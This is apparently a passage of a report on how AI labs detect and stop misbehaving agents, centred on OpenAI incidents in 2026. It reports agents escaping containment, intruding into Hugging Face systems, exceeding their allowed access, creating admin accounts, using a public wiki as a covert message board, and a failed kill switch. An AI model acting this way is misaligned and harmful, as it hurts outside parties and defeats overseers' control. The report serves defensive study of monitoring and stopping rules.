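The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. On Thursday 16 July, the company announced that it had detected them "earlier this week", which suggests Monday at the earliest, more than 30 hours after the first command. The company later extended paging to weekends, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, though it does not say this.

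Hugging Face also tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing records of the attack because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and advises other companies to have one ready.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

In August OpenAI changed what happens after an alert. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, along with its actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe the new procedure:

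1. When a monitor finds concerning activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. This is a goal, not a guarantee.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
3. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the rule when OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The two limits allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause, plus the time the monitor takes to find something. In July, the agents took more than ten hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. At Knight, the whole loss took 45 minutes, so the same rule could have allowed all of it.

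Under the new rule, the test stops unless somebody finds a sufficient reason to continue. In June it continued because the responders, who knew the alert was accurate, judged that it didn't call for a stop. A strict reading of the new rule would have required them to pause the test, since an accurate alert isn't false just because it seems unimportant.

The deadline could also push tired responders to dismiss an alert as false too quickly, especially if they know how much a pause would delay a colleague's experiment. OpenAI could limit this by having a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts.

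### A replay with hindsight

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The company claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

There are good reasons to discount this result. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the replay partly tests them on examples that shaped them. Hindsight doesn't always inflate a result much. For example, Dubey's fixed checks did almost as well on later runs as on the failures he had studied, but he knew this only because he tried them on both. Replaying one incident also doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught this incident too, but staff might soon have stopped taking its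 pages seriously.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a later replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But by the technical report's timeline, agents first reached the internet after the rebuild early on 8 July, over three days before the breach. Either the monitor raised no alert at that first contact, or OpenAI counted a later step as the escape.

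Even if the page had arrived when OpenAI claims, someone would have had to act on it. On 27 June an actual alert reached responders, and the test continued. OpenAI's claim is plausible for detection, but stopping the agents would have depended on the pause rule as much as on the monitor.

### The rule's first real emergency

On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was the first such access OpenAI had reported since the August changes, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

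Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is well within both limits, and it is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI could not have adjusted the monitors to this incident beforehand. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations, with people responding at the end.

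The automatic stop worked less well than the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the kill switch failed. According to *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, from the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva, a mechanism that should have halted the training run automatically did not work, and engineers had to end it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in under three months.

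One fast detection is also weak evidence of how much the monitors miss. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If so, the system could have caught one escape quickly but failed to stop another the same weekend.

### Delays in other incidents

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. In May, OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers later uncovered some 15,000 edits. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* adds that a volunteer moderator had noticed the spam much earlier, on 2 June, and repaired the site three weeks before anyone from OpenAI arrived. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. The moderator kept deleting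 around 100 pages a day but could not stop the agents creating them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more control over a test it ran itself. OpenAI reports that a model used real outside accounts and services that the test did not cover. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It then stopped the tests and isolated the machines.

| Incident in 2026 | Interval | Length |
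|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Moderator notices, to OpenAI's arrival | About 3 weeks |
| Hugging Face | First command on its servers, to OpenAI's link with its own agents | About 9 days |
| OpenAI's research systems, July | Alert, to first attempt to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| AISI's test | Detection, to containment | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Breach, to start of human review | About 18 minutes |

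The intervals begin and end at different points, so they can't be used to rank the organisations. The shortest were in cases where the people who received the alert also controlled the system. Other delays are harder to measure. Kahn writes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

### Who may stop the system

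The person on call should be able to stop the system without a manager's permission and without first finding the cause. Knight Capital's engineers looked for the cause while losses grew by millions of dollars a minute, and their attempted repair made the fault worse. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to diagnose the fault.

Restarting an agent can require more people than stopping it. If the responder stops the agent by mistake, a colleague can correct that the same morning, but restarting a faulty agent may do harm that nobody can undo. Under the EU rule, for example, software can disable a strategy, but a designated person must turn it back on. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

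The responder also needs a way to stop everything the agent started. After the July alert, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 file stores used for messages. The company is now building tools to halt tests by the type of task, agent or workload, so responders don't have to find each one by hand.

### What an automatic stop costs when the alert is false

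At the bank, a 30-minute pause rule would have changed nothing on the afternoon of the faulty app update, because the analyst suspended the agent 30 minutes after the page. A five-minute rule would have spared 150 customers a wrong lock, saving $9,000 at $60 each. But if the surge in locks had been a response to a real attack, the same rule would have suspended an agent that was protecting customers.

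Let f be the probability that the system really is malfunctioning, h the harm it does per minute in that case, and s the cost per minute of stopping a system that is working properly. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's threshold for acting, stopping is better when

f > s ÷ (h + s)

The table applies this rule to the bank's invented figures and to Knight's average loss.

| Situation | h, per minute | s, per minute | Stop when f exceeds |
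|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, with analysts ready to approve locks | $360 | $200 | 36% |
| Bank, with nobody available | $1,200 | $10,000 | 89% |
| Knight, if stopping cost $100,000 a minute in lost business | $10 million | $100,000 | 1% |

In the first row, a false stop during an attack delays 400 locks an hour, and each delay costs $30 in expected theft. In the second row, thieves can take the full $1,500 from each unprotected account. Wrong locks also cost more because nobody is there to reverse them.

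The right default when nobody answers therefore depends on what the system does. Pausing a model in training usually loses computing time and causes delay, and OpenAI plans to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. For the bank's agent at night, stopping completely would be a poor default without very strong evidence of a malfunction. The bank should page a second analyst and, until one answers, restrict the agent to the milder measure of holding transfers to new payees.

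An automatic stop should begin with the run that raised the alert and widen only if there is evidence that other runs are affected. Ending one test disrupts less work than stopping all use of a company's most capable models, as OpenAI did after 20 September until it had strengthened its systems. If an automatic stop often halts useful work for no reason, staff will be tempted to disable it, as pilots do with a collision-avoidance system that keeps interfering.

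An untested stop may also fail when needed, as OpenAI's did in September. The bank should run the stop on equipment the agent can't reach and test it regularly. At 15 locks an hour, a test that suspends the agent for one minute would delay a lock only about one time in five.
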